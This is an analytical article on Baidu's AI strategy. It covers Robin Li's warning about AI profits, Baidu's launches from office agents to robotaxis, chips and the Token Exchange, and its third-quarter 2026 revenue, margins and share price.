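Baidu gives a similar account of its internal audits, in which AI suggests what to check, and the auditors correct its suggestions and add their corrections to a set of rules. AI now carries out 40% of audit checks automatically, according to Caixin's sponsored article, which uses data supplied by Baidu. That figure doesn't show whether the auditors now find more errors, or find the same number at lower cost.

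A Chinese hotel group used a Baidu agent to adjust room prices, and room revenue at the trial hotels rose by 10%. Li wants to see more results like this. Knowing how much of the increase was due to the agent would require comparing the trial hotels with similar hotels that didn't use it over the same period.

### Other reasons for flat profits

Li may be right about organisation, but other explanations for why AI hasn't raised profits are also plausible, and they have different consequences for his bubble warning.

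Competition may be forcing companies to pass the gains from AI on to customers. Suppose every furniture maker sells chairs for RMB500 that cost RMB450 to make, and AI saves each of them RMB10 a chair for a fee of RMB2. The cost falls to RMB442, competition pushes the price down to RMB492, and each maker still earns RMB50 a chair, so a survey would show no gain in profit. But a maker that cancelled its AI would have costs of RMB450 and earn only RMB42 a chair, so it has good reason to keep paying.

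If this is happening, Li's premise is true but his warning doesn't follow from it, because companies can keep paying for AI that never raises their profits. Competition could also explain why executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues saw output improve more than revenue, since each worker makes more chairs but the chairs sell for less.

AI may also cost too much. Li told the audience at Baidu World that managers were asking why they spent more and more on tokens while revenue and profit did not grow. According to Peck, one executive told colleagues about inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. In McKinsey's survey, about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

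For the typical company, though, AI spending is too small to explain why earnings may not rise. The median large company surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small one $357. If an employee costs $70,000 a year and works 1,900 hours, saving ten useful hours a year would more than cover even the larger sum. Costs matter more to heavy users, but these companies often gain the most from AI. In McKinsey's survey, the 6% with the largest profits from AI were about three times as likely as the rest to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents.

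Another possibility is that companies need more time. Baslandze and colleagues note that the productivity gains executives reported for 2025 were close to the revenue-based gains they expected in 2026, which would fit revenue lagging productivity by about a year. But expectations are weak evidence. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% later reported that it had. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes research that found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity. If companies do need more time, whether there is a bubble depends on whether customers are willing to wait that long.

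Finally, companies may be using AI for the wrong things, as Li suggested in Shenzhen. Baslandze and colleagues found the clearest gains at companies that adopted AI to improve products or reach customers. Each aim was associated with about 0.8 percentage points more productivity growth in 2025, while cutting labour costs showed no clear link. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the invoice agent may be a less promising purchase than one that helps design a better chair. Companies may also struggle to choose the right uses. TechInformed reports that, in a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

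Sometimes a company knows of a better use for AI but is afraid of it. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that banks worry they'll have to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Any company that thinks it might be liable "is just stopping the activity", he said. Reorganising won't fix that unless somebody also settles who pays for an agent's mistakes.

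The strongest statistical support for Li's own explanation comes from McKinsey. Nearly three quarters of the companies with the largest profits from AI had fundamentally redesigned their procedures, compared with a quarter of the others. But the high-profit group was small, with 92 respondents against 1,429 in the other group. About 16% of the roughly 420 respondents whose companies had redesigned their procedures were in the high-profit group, compared with about 2% of those whose companies hadn't. Companies that redesigned were therefore much more likely to make large profits from AI, but most still didn't. Some may have redesigned badly or too recently. Successful companies may also find it easier to reorganise, which could explain part of the link.

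These explanations can all be partly true. By the late 1990s economists had blamed the disappointing results of computers on poor statistics, wasted spending and the time people needed to learn. David argued that a major new technology was likely to produce all three at once. Better data could still show which matters most for AI.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Competition | Prices fall across the industry, and a company that gives up AI does worse than its rivals |
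| AI bills | Profit before AI costs rises, and the bills use up the increase |
| Too little time | Companies that started earlier gain more from the same tools and uses |
| Poorly chosen uses | Some uses raise profit and others don't, even within one company |
| Unchanged organisation | AI gains much more where the company has redesigned the work |

Ordinary surveys can't separate most of these explanations, because companies that redesign their work also tend to start earlier, spend more and choose more ambitious uses. A large company could run a randomized trial instead. For example, an insurer with 40 similar branches could randomly choose ten to get AI, ten to have their work redesigned, ten to get both and ten to get neither. After two years, it would compare the branches' profits after subtracting the cost of the AI and the redesign.

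If AI alone raises profit by 1%, redesign alone by 4% and both together by 5%, most of the gain comes from redesign, and the insurer could get that part without AI. If both together raise profit by 12% instead, most of the gain depends on doing both, as Li says. Baidu's digital-human unit merged its jobs and introduced BiuBiuAgent as parts of the same change, so its results can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

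## What Baidu has built and launched

Li has told others to build applications instead of models, but he has kept Baidu launching products at all four of his layers. The table lists the main launches since 2023. Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* (2025) covers the November 2025 launches, and Xinhua covers most of those from November 2026.

| Layer | 2023 to mid-2025 | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
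| Applications | ERNIE Bot | Famou, an industrial agent | Baidu Dazi (March), stand-alone Kuku (August), Famou 3.0 and a drama studio in Yijing (November) |
| Models | ERNIE 4.0, 4.5 and 4.5 Turbo | ERNIE 5.0 preview | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a search model and a facial-expression model (November) |
| Cloud infrastructure | Qianfan | Tianchi supernodes announced | Token Exchange, Tianchi 1024 (November; on sale in 2027) |
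| Chips | Kunlun P800 | Kunlun M100 and M300 announced | M100 close to mass production |

AI search and the Apollo Go robotaxis are missing because Baidu has expanded both gradually since before 2023.

According to DoNews, the fullest product presentations in the main session of Baidu World 2026 were for two applications, Dazi and Kuku. This may be a better sign of which layer matters most to Baidu than a list of launches, which doesn't show how many people worked on each one.

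### Search and the office agents

Most people who use Baidu's AI probably do so through its search engine, which now answers many questions itself instead of only listing links. Baidu says it is putting users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). This makes AI search a very clear example of putting the application first.

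The Baidu app no longer shows only links, but it is still losing users. It had 655 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2026, 644 million in the second and 604 million in September, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). The September figure is about 11% below the 679 million it had in December 2025. 快马财媒 thinks young people are taking their questions to ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and other apps. The timing fits, but many people use several apps, and the totals don't show where users went. More people might have left if Baidu had kept showing only links.

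Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September, Alibaba's Qwen 158 million and DeepSeek 123 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile that DoNews cites. The average Doubao user opened it 72 times that month, compared with fewer than 20 times for ERNIE's own app.

Baidu also has hopes for a newer product, Baidu Dazi (百度搭子), a general agent for office work that it launched on 22 March 2026. In Chinese slang, a *dazi* is a companion for one activity, such as lunch or badminton. The user describes a task and the agent carries it out. In November Baidu made Dazi the common entry point for all its specialised agents. It also let other developers use Dazi's "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of the steps. The hotel group that raised room revenue by 10% in a trial had built its pricing agent on Dazi.

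Dazi had 9.77 million monthly users after growing by 1,567.5% in a quarter, so it must have had fewer than 600,000 a quarter earlier. Even after that growth, Doubao had 43 times as many users as Dazi. The comparison is a little unfair, because far more people want a chatbot than an office agent, but Dazi ranked only tenth on QuestMobile's list of Chinese AI apps.

Kuku (库库), which Baidu calls KooKo abroad, grew out of the company's document library and its online storage service. People upload their files and have Kuku analyse them or draft new documents, drawing on a collection that includes 750 million academic papers in Chinese and English. Kuku has 50 million monthly users worldwide, and KooKo has had 12 million users in total. The 50 million is five times Dazi's audience, but Kuku started with everyone who already kept files with Baidu, so some of them may have done little more than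 open it in an app they already used.

The two products overlap. DoNews's reviewer uses both heavily, can do most everyday tasks in either, and found that working in Dazi felt much like working in rival agents. A year earlier Baidu was promoting another general agent, GenFlow, which had passed 20 million users. Li complained in 2023 that Chinese companies were all building the same model, and many of them now seem to be building the same agent, including Baidu, which has built at least two versions. This duplication may turn out to be as useful as the duplication among models was, but it suggests that moving effort from models to applications doesn't get rid of waste.

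### Two narrower tools

Yijing (一镜) makes digital humans and video. One of its digital humans conducted the most prominent interview with Li at Baidu World. In November Baidu added a studio for making short animated dramas, from the first idea through script and storyboard to the finished film. The studio can also adapt the plot, characters and setting of a hit for another country. Baidu says video costs RMB0.2 a second. At that price, a series of 60 episodes lasting 90 seconds each would cost RMB1,080, or RMB5,400 if the creator discarded four out of five shots. The cost of making Baidu's most lifelike digital humans fell by about 80% between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

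Famou (伐谋) looks for better solutions to industrial problems by trying many and improving on the best. One customer, Haigao Laser, has four robot arms that cut the same workpiece together. An engineer has to decide which arm cuts which section and when each starts, without the arms colliding. Just twelve sections can be divided among the arms in nearly 17 million ways, before considering the order. Famou predicts how long each operation will take, searches for a good division of the work, and then checks the paths for collisions. Planning used to take four to eight hours and now takes about ten minutes, according to data Baidu gave Caixin.

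That is a real problem with a measurable result, and working on it is much closer to what Li recommends than building another chatbot. The work is at an early stage. Haigao has taken one workpiece through the whole process and is still testing other types and batch production. Baidu says that Famou has customers in 25 of China's 41 industrial categories, but 25 customers would be enough to make that true.

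Baidu has also begun sending engineers to work at customers' sites, where they install a system and report what the product lacks. They have covered more than 100 uses in finance, energy, manufacturing and other industries. If companies mainly struggle to fit AI into their work, as Li believes, these engineers may help them more than new features would.

### Apollo Go, Li's favourite example

In Shenzhen, Li used the robotaxi as his example of a typical application. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, operated or tested in 30 cities by October 2026, up from 22 a year earlier. It runs without anyone at the wheel in Abu Dhabi and in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet during the third quarter. It is also testing in London with Uber and Lyft. In the third quarter of 2025 it gave 3.1 million rides, or about 240,000 a week, according to TechNode's *Baidu Q3 adjusted net profit declines while AI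 revenue grows* (2025).

Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total to over 390 million. If each car drives 250 km a day, covering that distance in a quarter would take about 1,500 cars. Spread over 30 cities, a fleet of that size would make Apollo Go a small service in most of them, although driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170% in one quarter.

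Li's claim that driverless cars are about ten times as safe as human drivers is hard to check, because none of the accounts of his remarks gives the crash figures behind it. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026) quotes Baidu only as "maintaining an excellent safety record." Even 390 million km is not much for judging deaths. If human drivers on the same roads killed one person every 100 million km, they would kill about four people over that distance. If Apollo Go were only twice as safe, it would still have about a one in seven chance of having killed nobody. A record of no deaths would be encouraging, but it wouldn't establish that Apollo Go is ten times as safe. Comparing injury crashes on similar roads would be a better test, because injuries are more common than deaths.

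The robotaxi partly suits Li's general argument, because passengers pay for a finished trip and don't care how many tokens or chips it took. But it is an odd example of the problem he was warning about, because passengers don't have to reorganise anything to benefit, and the service is limited mostly by regulation, the supply of cars and how well they drive. Li himself asked governments to open more roads.

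Driverless cars also took a long time to develop. At Baidu World, Li said that robots are now about where driverless cars were in 2016. Ten years later, driverless cars are a working business in some cities and are still being tested in others.

### General models and models for one product

Baidu previewed ERNIE 5.5 Flash on the eve of the conference. The model can process up to a million tokens at once, enough for more than 300 invoices of 3,000 tokens each. A small component selects which groups of parameters handle each token, so the model uses only 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters per token. It therefore needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic it would need if it used them all. All 280 billion must still be in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

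Agents call a model repeatedly, so a cheap, fast one like ERNIE 5.5 Flash fits Li's case for putting applications first. But it is also a new entry in the race he criticised. Baidu advertises the model's competitive scores on public tests such as Terminal-Bench, and planned to publish its parameters on 25 November for developers everywhere, according to 红星资本局's *百度李彦宏最新判断* (2026).

The research firm IDC ranked Baidu fourth in China by revenue from selling access to language models in the first half of 2026, behind Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business. Wu Tian, who had led Baidu's foundation-model research for about a year, left shortly before the launch to join the machinery maker Sany. Several news outlets reported that a senior engineer in charge of ERNIE's later training also left.

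The two other models Baidu released in November are closer to what Li has recommended. It built one for its search engine, where the model has to understand complicated questions, use tools and answer a huge number of people quickly. It built the other for Yijing, to give characters in videos finer facial expressions and movements.

Designing a model for one product changes what counts as a good model. Suppose model A answers 92% of hard questions correctly but takes 20 seconds, while model B answers 88% correctly in two seconds. A public ranking by accuracy would put A first because it doesn't measure speed. In a search engine, though, perhaps 40% of people would leave before A finished, so only 55% would get a correct answer from it, compared with nearly 88% from B. Search engineers would therefore choose B.

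The search model gets some of its speed from what Baidu calls sparse attention. To interpret a token, a language model normally compares it with every token before it, so a text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons, and one twice as long needs four times as many. Sparse attention limits the comparisons to the tokens most likely to matter. If each token were compared with at most 500 others, the 10,000-token text would need about five million comparisons. The model may overlook something important as a result, and how much that matters depends on the product. An engineer building a search engine can measure the effect on real searches.

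This kind of work is less wasteful than the race of 2023, when companies trained similar general models without knowing what they were for. But it doesn't remove the need for that race, because developers usually make a specialised model by adapting a general one that somebody has already built. Baidu now sells both specialised models to other companies through Qianfan, where they compete with other developers' models.

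### Chips for agents and machines for giant models

Baidu designed the Kunlun M100 mainly for low-cost inference, which makes sense if agents will make up most of the demand. It is unclear how far along the chip is. Xinhua reported on 12 November that it had reached the market on schedule, but Baidu said in its results four days later that the chip would be ready for mass production by the end of the year. Both could be true if Baidu has sold only early units.

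The Tianchi 1024 is a supernode, a system of 1,024 accelerators with connections fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. The connections matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. At one byte per parameter, ERNIE 5.5 Flash takes up 280 gigabytes, so several chips must each hold a part of it and keep exchanging results. If a step takes eight milliseconds of calculation and eight of exchange, the chips sit idle half the time. Faster connections that cut the exchange to two milliseconds would reduce the idle time to 20%.

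Baidu says that one Tianchi 1024 can support training a model with five trillion parameters, about 18 times as many as ERNIE 5.5 Flash has. It plans to sell the system from 2027 and says that its network design could link as many as 500,000 accelerators. Customers can also use such machines for inference, but the parameter figure Baidu advertises appeals to companies that want to train enormous models, which Li has spent three years telling most companies not to do.

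Owning both the chip and the model has produced at least one concrete benefit. Baidu's engineers used an automated research system, ERNIE Evolve, to speed up ERNIE 5.5 Flash on the older P800 chip. They set the goal, marked which code the system could change and kept their usual tests. The system then proposed changes, rewrote the code, ran experiments and recorded the failures, including one idea that made the model 14% slower. In a test that measured quick responses, the best version produced text 6.2 times as fast as the starting version, though the size of that gain depends on how slow the starting version was. Still, a company that controls the chip, the model and the software between them can adjust more than one that rents all three.

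### How the Token Exchange checks a seller

Many companies can sell access to the same open model, resellers offer it too, and prices vary widely. Li said at Baidu World that the resellers take no responsibility for quality or reliability, and that buyers can't tell whether they are getting the right model. A seller that charges for a large model but secretly runs a small one saves most of the computing cost.

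Baidu's answer is the 词元所, which Baidu (2026) calls the Token Exchange in English. Li compares it to a stock exchange that attracts good companies and helps investors find them. 杨's *百度世界大会2026* (2026) and Caixin describe how it works:

1. A supplier applies, and Baidu checks its credentials.
2. Baidu compares the "fingerprint" of the supplier's model with that of the genuine one. It also tests what the model can do, how fast it runs and how often it is available.
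3. If the model passes, Baidu lists it beside other suppliers' versions, with the price, the delay before the first token and the share of calls that succeed.
4. The buyer connects its software to the exchange once and can then switch between suppliers without rewriting it.
5. Baidu keeps making spot checks and monitors calls as they happen.
6. It scores suppliers on service quality, keeping promises, security and commercial conduct. It turns the scores into credit ratings, warns users when a rating falls and keeps the record open to the public.

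Fingerprinting works because different models answer the same question in different ways. Baidu hasn't said in these accounts exactly how it compares the answers, but in a simple version, the tester would send 200 carefully chosen questions. If the genuine model gives the expected kind of answer 95% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time, an honest supplier should score 190, give or take a few, and one that always uses the substitute should score about 120.

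A cleverer cheat would use the substitute for only some requests. If it substituted one request in five, it would score about 176, which is still suspiciously low, but at one in twenty it would score about 187, which an honest supplier could easily get by bad luck. A supplier might also recognise the test questions and use the genuine model only for those. The later spot checks therefore matter at least as much as the entry test, and they have to look like ordinary requests.

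Even honest suppliers differ a great deal. Caixin cites tests by Artificial Analysis of two companies offering the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash. One finished a task in about nine minutes for $0.48, while the other took about 49 minutes and cost $0.41. The furniture maker could use the slower supplier to check invoices overnight but not to answer a waiting customer. It should also compare success rates, because the slower supplier would become the more expensive one if more than about 15% of its tasks failed and had to be paid for again.

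### Better applications or more tokens

The exchange grew quickly. On 5 November, a week before the formal launch, it listed 42 models and had handled 398 million calls in seven days, according to 金融界's *百度模型服务平台“词元所”上线，汇集42款大模型* (2026). By the launch it was processing over 700 billion tokens a day, or roughly 14,000 per call. Calls that long suggest much of the traffic comes from agents and long documents rather than casual chat. On the first day, more than 100 further suppliers applied to join and more than 1,000 customers connected.

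It lets application developers compare prices, avoid fraud and replace a supplier that fails. Those with little bargaining power probably gain most. Developers also have more reason to shop around than they used to, because the average token seems to have become much more expensive. IDC estimates that revenue from selling access to models in China grew nearly tenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of tokens grew only a little over fivefold. A shift towards video models may explain part of the difference.

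But the exchange sells tokens and doesn't help a company decide what to use AI for, the problem Li, speaking in Shenzhen, called most urgent. A manager who complains that token bills keep rising while profits don't could pay less per token through the exchange and still get the same disappointing results. Caixin points out that Baidu earns money from a sale even if the customer chooses another company's model, so its income from the exchange rises as customers spend more.

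Small data centres also benefit. 紫牛新闻's *百度词元所发布首日* (2026) quotes Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, who says that some of them have computing capacity but can't find customers, even while the most advanced chips are scarce. The exchange lets them sell this spare capacity. Using existing machines is a sensible way to reduce waste, and the exchange may also encourage their owners to buy more.

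The comparison with a stock exchange has a weakness, because Baidu lists its own ERNIE models next to those of its competitors. It also sets the tests, gives the ratings and probably decides which models buyers see first. Li calls the exchange neutral. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in 中国商报's *百度推出大模型交易所* (2026), expects it to give Baidu more influence over how users reach models, and says it still has to prove it can be fair. Publishing the test methods and letting someone else rate ERNIE would help prove that.

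In 2023 Li called China's surplus of models a waste. By 2026 more than one new model was appearing on most days, and the exchange gave Baidu a way to earn money from the surplus. The exchange also fits Li's case for applications, because a market where buyers can switch models easily should push model prices down and leave more money for applications. ERNIE's prices would come under the same pressure, so Baidu is betting that it can earn more from running the market, or from its applications, than it loses on ERNIE.

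### The case for doing everything

Only some of these launches fit Li's case for putting applications first. Baidu did follow it when it accepted lower income to improve search, built models for particular products and sent engineers to customers. But the Tianchi 1024 and the Token Exchange are mainly ways to sell computing and tokens. According to DoNews, Li agreed that selling tokens currently earns more than selling applications, but he called this a temporary stage and said applications would one day earn more. He made this claim about earnings more plainly than in any of the speeches from 2023 to 2025 described earlier.

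On this reading, Baidu sells products that people will pay for now and builds others that it expects them to pay for later. This explanation is reasonable, but almost any set of launches would fit it. It would be more convincing if Baidu said what would make it abandon a layer.

Li's other justification is that the layers improve each other. He speaks of models and agents "evolving together". The search model is a fair example, since Baidu designed it to meet the demands of search, and the faster ERNIE on Kunlun chips is another. Neither example shows that Baidu has to own every layer. A developer can adapt an open model to its own product and rent chips from whoever runs that model best.

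Owning every layer has not brought Baidu the most users. Baidu had its own chips, its own models and more than 600 million people using its app when ByteDance's Doubao overtook ERNIE Bot. Doubao's lead suggests that people choose an application for reasons other than how many layers its maker owns. It isn't evidence against combining layers, since ByteDance also makes models and sells cloud computing.

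The Paper reported that Li, speaking in Shenzhen, advised businesses working with foreign partners to focus and not spread their ideas and effort too widely. He said each partner should contribute what it does best. The advice also applies to Baidu, which was then designing chips, building supernodes, training models, running a marketplace, operating taxis in 30 cities and promoting two office agents that do much the same work.

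## Where Baidu's AI revenue comes from and what it costs

Baidu published its results for the third quarter of 2026 on 16 November, the day before Li's warning. Total revenue was RMB30.8 billion, down 1% from a year earlier. The general business, which leaves out the video company iQIYI, took in RMB25.0 billion, up 1%. What Baidu sells changed a great deal, even though these totals hardly moved.

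### Three lines of AI revenue

The table compares amounts for the three lines of Baidu's core AI business with those from a year earlier. 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) reports the 2026 amounts from Baidu's Hong Kong filing, and 快马财媒 gives the 2025 amounts.

| Line | Q3 2025 (RMB billion) | Share | Q3 2026 (RMB billion) | Share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 44% | 8.2 | 62% | +4.0 |
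| AI applications | 2.6 | 27% | 2.6 | 20% | 0 |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 29% | 2.4 | 18% | −0.4 |
| Core AI business | 9.6 | 100% | 13.2 | 100% | +3.6 |

Infrastructure revenue grew by more than total revenue from the core AI business because AI-native marketing revenue shrank. Applications fell from more than a quarter of Baidu's AI revenue to a fifth.

Baidu prefers to stress AI's share of its general business, which rose from 39% to 53%, according to 东方财富网's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026). Part of that rise came from a fall in revenue from what Baidu calls its traditional business, from RMB12.5 billion to RMB9.4 billion. If that revenue had stayed level, the same AI revenue would have made up only 47% of the total.

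The traditional business seems to be almost entirely ordinary advertising, since its revenue plus that of AI-native marketing nearly equals Baidu's total advertising revenue. That total fell by 22%, from RMB15.3 billion to RMB11.9 billion. Over the same year, the Baidu app's monthly users fell from 708 million to 604 million, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). If advertising revenue had fallen only as fast as user numbers, it would have been about RMB13.1 billion. Baidu blames the advertising decline on the economy and competition as well as its approach to AI search.

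### The quarters in between

AI first accounted for more than half of the general business's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, infrastructure brought in RMB7.3 billion, applications RMB2.5 billion and AI-native marketing RMB2.6 billion, according to 凤凰网. Applications revenue has stayed within about RMB0.1 billion of that level, while infrastructure revenue was already most of its third-quarter total.

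Infrastructure revenue growth rose from 50% in the second quarter of 2026 to 94% in the third, partly because the comparison quarter in 2025 was weak. Second-quarter revenue was RMB7.3 billion, so 50% growth implies about RMB4.9 billion a year earlier. Revenue then fell to RMB4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Measured against the RMB4.9 billion, third-quarter 2026 revenue was up 67%, which is still very fast. It was up 11% from the second quarter of 2026.

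AI-native marketing is a reason to doubt that such growth rates will last. It grew by 262% in the third quarter of 2025, and Baidu described it as a second source of growth beside its traditional business, 中国商报 reports. A year later it was shrinking by 15%.

### Why nobody outside Baidu can split the infrastructure line

Baidu told analysts on the call that GPU cloud, Kunlun chips and access to models together brought in more than half of AI cloud infrastructure revenue, according to 东方财富网. The rest presumably comes from ordinary cloud work such as storing data and hosting software.

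Baidu publishes growth rates for some of the parts but not their sizes, so the published figures fit more than one breakdown. GPU cloud revenue grew by 191% in the third quarter. If it reached RMB3.5 billion, up from RMB1.2 billion a year earlier, the rest of the line grew from RMB3.0 billion to RMB4.7 billion. If it reached RMB5.0 billion, the rest grew only from RMB2.5 billion to RMB3.2 billion.

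Revenue from outside customers' use of models on Qianfan grew even faster, by 1,159%, but it was probably still small. Caixin's sponsored article cites IDC, which put sales of model access in China at RMB10.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Language models made up about 47% of that, or RMB5.0 billion. Baidu ranked fourth, so its share could be no more than a quarter, or RMB1.25 billion. That is at most about RMB0.6 billion a quarter on average, less than a tenth of Baidu's infrastructure revenue in the second quarter. This maximum excludes video models and any growth since June, but models very probably remained a small part of infrastructure revenue.

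Even full disclosure would not show exactly how much each layer earns, because one payment can cover several layers. When the furniture maker's agent sends an invoice to ERNIE, and ERNIE runs on Kunlun chips in Baidu's own data centre, the RMB0.05 token bill pays for a model, a cloud service and a chip. Baidu could divide that payment among the three in many defensible ways.

### Less advertising, thinner margins

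Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company pays the direct costs of what it sells. Baidu's fell from 41.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.4% a year later. Gross profit dropped from RMB12.9 billion to RMB10.9 billion on almost the same revenue.

Showing one more advertisement beside a search result costs Baidu very little, but to rent out more computing power it has to buy chips, house them and pay for electricity. 快马财媒 puts the usual gross margin on search advertising at more than 70%. At 70%, the RMB3.4 billion of advertising revenue that Baidu lost over the year would have produced about RMB2.4 billion of gross profit.

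The general business lost only about RMB1.8 billion of gross profit, so everything else must have added RMB0.6 billion. Almost all the new revenue was the extra RMB4.0 billion from infrastructure, which suggests that each additional yuan of infrastructure revenue produced roughly 15 fen of gross profit. The true figure may be higher, because Baidu also paid more for visitors sent by other sites and apps, which would have lowered the margin on its remaining advertising.

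The shift from advertising to computing explains less of the fall in the general business's gross margin between the second and third quarters of 2026, from 44.5% to 39.4%. The business's gross profit fell by about RMB1.3 billion, while advertising revenue fell by only RMB1.2 billion. Even if the lost advertisements had cost nothing to show, losing them could not account for the whole drop in profit, so other costs must have risen too.

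Baidu's margins had also been falling for longer than the year-on-year comparison shows. Baidu (2025) reported revenue of RMB33.6 billion for the third quarter of 2024. It said its costs rose 12% over the next year to RMB18.3 billion, mainly because of its AI cloud and content, so they must have been about RMB16.3 billion in the 2024 quarter. Gross margin was therefore about 51% that quarter, and it fell more over the next year than in the year after.

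In the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's general business made an operating profit of RMB1.69 billion before share-based compensation costs. That was 24% less than a year earlier and 56% less than in the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网. Its operating margin on the same basis was 6.8%, down from 15.2% the quarter before.

Besides the thinner gross margin, Baidu set aside more money for bills that customers might not pay. It did not say which customers. If they are financially troubled buyers of AI services, this is an early case of what Li warned about, but they could just as well be advertisers.

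Baidu itself uses AI heavily, but it doesn't yet pass the test Li set for others in Shenzhen. Its operating profit before share-based pay fell over the year, even though it cut selling and administrative expenses by 17% and research spending by 7%. Some of the savings may come from its thousands of agents.

### From light assets to heavy ones

Baidu's spending supports Li's remark in Shenzhen that internet companies are becoming asset-heavy. Its capital expenditure rose from RMB3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to RMB11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to RMB7.3 billion in the third. Capital expenditure for those last two quarters totaled RMB18.7 billion, more than the RMB15.5 billion in revenue from AI cloud infrastructure over the same period.

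Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. Excluding iQIYI, Baidu's operations brought in RMB2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow was minus RMB4.7 billion, compared with minus RMB8.3 billion the quarter before. A year earlier, free cash flow for the whole company, including iQIYI, was minus RMB2.15 billion, according to Finviz's *Baidu Q3 Earnings & Revenues Beat Estimates Despite Y/Y Decline*.

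Baidu has borrowed to cover the gap. Its bank loans nearly doubled in nine months, from about RMB25.8 billion to RMB51.0 billion. Its leased assets also rose, from RMB9.3 billion to RMB25.3 billion, 凤凰网 found, though Baidu didn't say what it had leased. If it was data centres or servers, capital expenditure understates how fast Baidu is expanding, because a lease commits a company to years of payments without a large purchase at the start.

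Baidu has not yet deducted most of the cost of this equipment from its profit. If all RMB18.7 billion went on servers that last five years, their depreciation would be about RMB0.9 billion a quarter, more than half of the general business's latest operating profit. The third-quarter accounts already included some of this depreciation, and Baidu will also earn rent from the servers.

Some of Baidu's equipment has recently lost value. The RMB16.2 billion write-down of September 2025 was the main reason for that quarter's net loss of RMB11.2 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. In the same results, chief financial officer He Haijian said, "Our strategic AI investments are yielding strong returns." Both can be true if the older equipment did badly and the newer equipment did well. Deep News' *Baidu Q3 Earnings Call* (2025)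 reports that management told analysts the company had invested more than RMB100 billion in AI since launching ERNIE. The write-down equalled about a sixth of that sum, although it also covered other assets.

The write-down also makes later results look better, as in the earlier server example. If Baidu would otherwise have depreciated the RMB16.2 billion over four more years, the write-down cut depreciation by about RMB1.0 billion a quarter. Not all of that would have been a direct cost of sales, but gross margin in 2026 would probably have been even lower without the write-down.

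Baidu plans to list its Kunlun chip unit on the stock market, which would raise money for more chips, and He said in August 2026 that the process was still under way. He expected demand for Chinese chips to keep growing, especially for inference, but warned that supply might be tight in the short term. 凤凰网 notes that Baidu doesn't publish the unit's revenue or chip shipments. A listing would normally require the unit to publish its own accounts, which would show how much of Baidu's infrastructure revenue depends on chips.

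### How shareholders reacted

Baidu's American shares fell 5.4% on the night of the results. The next day its Hong Kong shares fell 5.8% to HK$70.90, their lowest close in five years. They had lost 46% since the end of 2025 and 56% since their January high.

Baidu's results probably explain most of the fall in its Hong Kong shares. Li gave his warning the same day, but its American shares had dropped almost as far before he spoke.

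Baidu's revenue matched the analysts' forecast in 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026), and its company-wide adjusted operating profit was RMB1.71 billion against an expected RMB1.67 billion. The Baidu app clearly disappointed, with about 600 million monthly users when two analysts had expected about 700 million. Investors may also have focused on the shrinking margin rather than the forecasts.

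Reuters, as relayed by 凤凰网, reported that some investors feared Baidu's models were falling behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, partly because ERNIE had gone without a major upgrade. The preview of ERNIE 5.5 Flash got a much cooler response than earlier versions. Li had promised in August to bring ERNIE back into the first rank of foundation models. So neither these investors nor Li treated the model as a commodity that any supplier could provide.

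At the closing price, Baidu was worth about HK$194 billion, or roughly RMB167 billion, less than the RMB276.6 billion it held in cash and investments. This comparison leaves out what Baidu owes, but investors would hardly value the company so low if they expected it to use that money well. Baidu has spent $373 million buying back shares since the start of 2026 and expects to announce its first dividend by the end of the year.

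### Praising applications, living on computing

快马财媒 criticized Baidu in a headline for still toiling for computing power. Li has said since 2023 that value lies in applications, but all of the growth in Baidu's AI revenue came from infrastructure.

This doesn't make a strong case that Li is a hypocrite. Applications need computers that someone has to run, and Li never told cloud companies to stop running them. He can also believe that applications will matter most while selling what customers want today.

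The charge weakens his forecast more. Baidu should have been as well placed as anyone to turn Li's advice into revenue, but its application revenue was flat even though people were using the AI features more. Among daily users of Baidu's document library and online storage, the share using AI there was 60.7% higher in September than a year earlier. Baidu looks a lot like the companies Li described in Shenzhen, which use more AI without earning more from it.

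Li said at Baidu World, four days before the results, that tokens earn more than applications only for now. He called the reverse, where applications earn more, "a reasonable mechanism", in a translation of his words in DoNews.

Measured by revenue, that day looks distant. Applications revenue would have to more than triple to reach RMB8.2 billion a quarter. That would take almost 40 years at 3% a year, its growth rate in the second quarter. It would take four to five years at 30% a year, but only if infrastructure revenue stopped growing.

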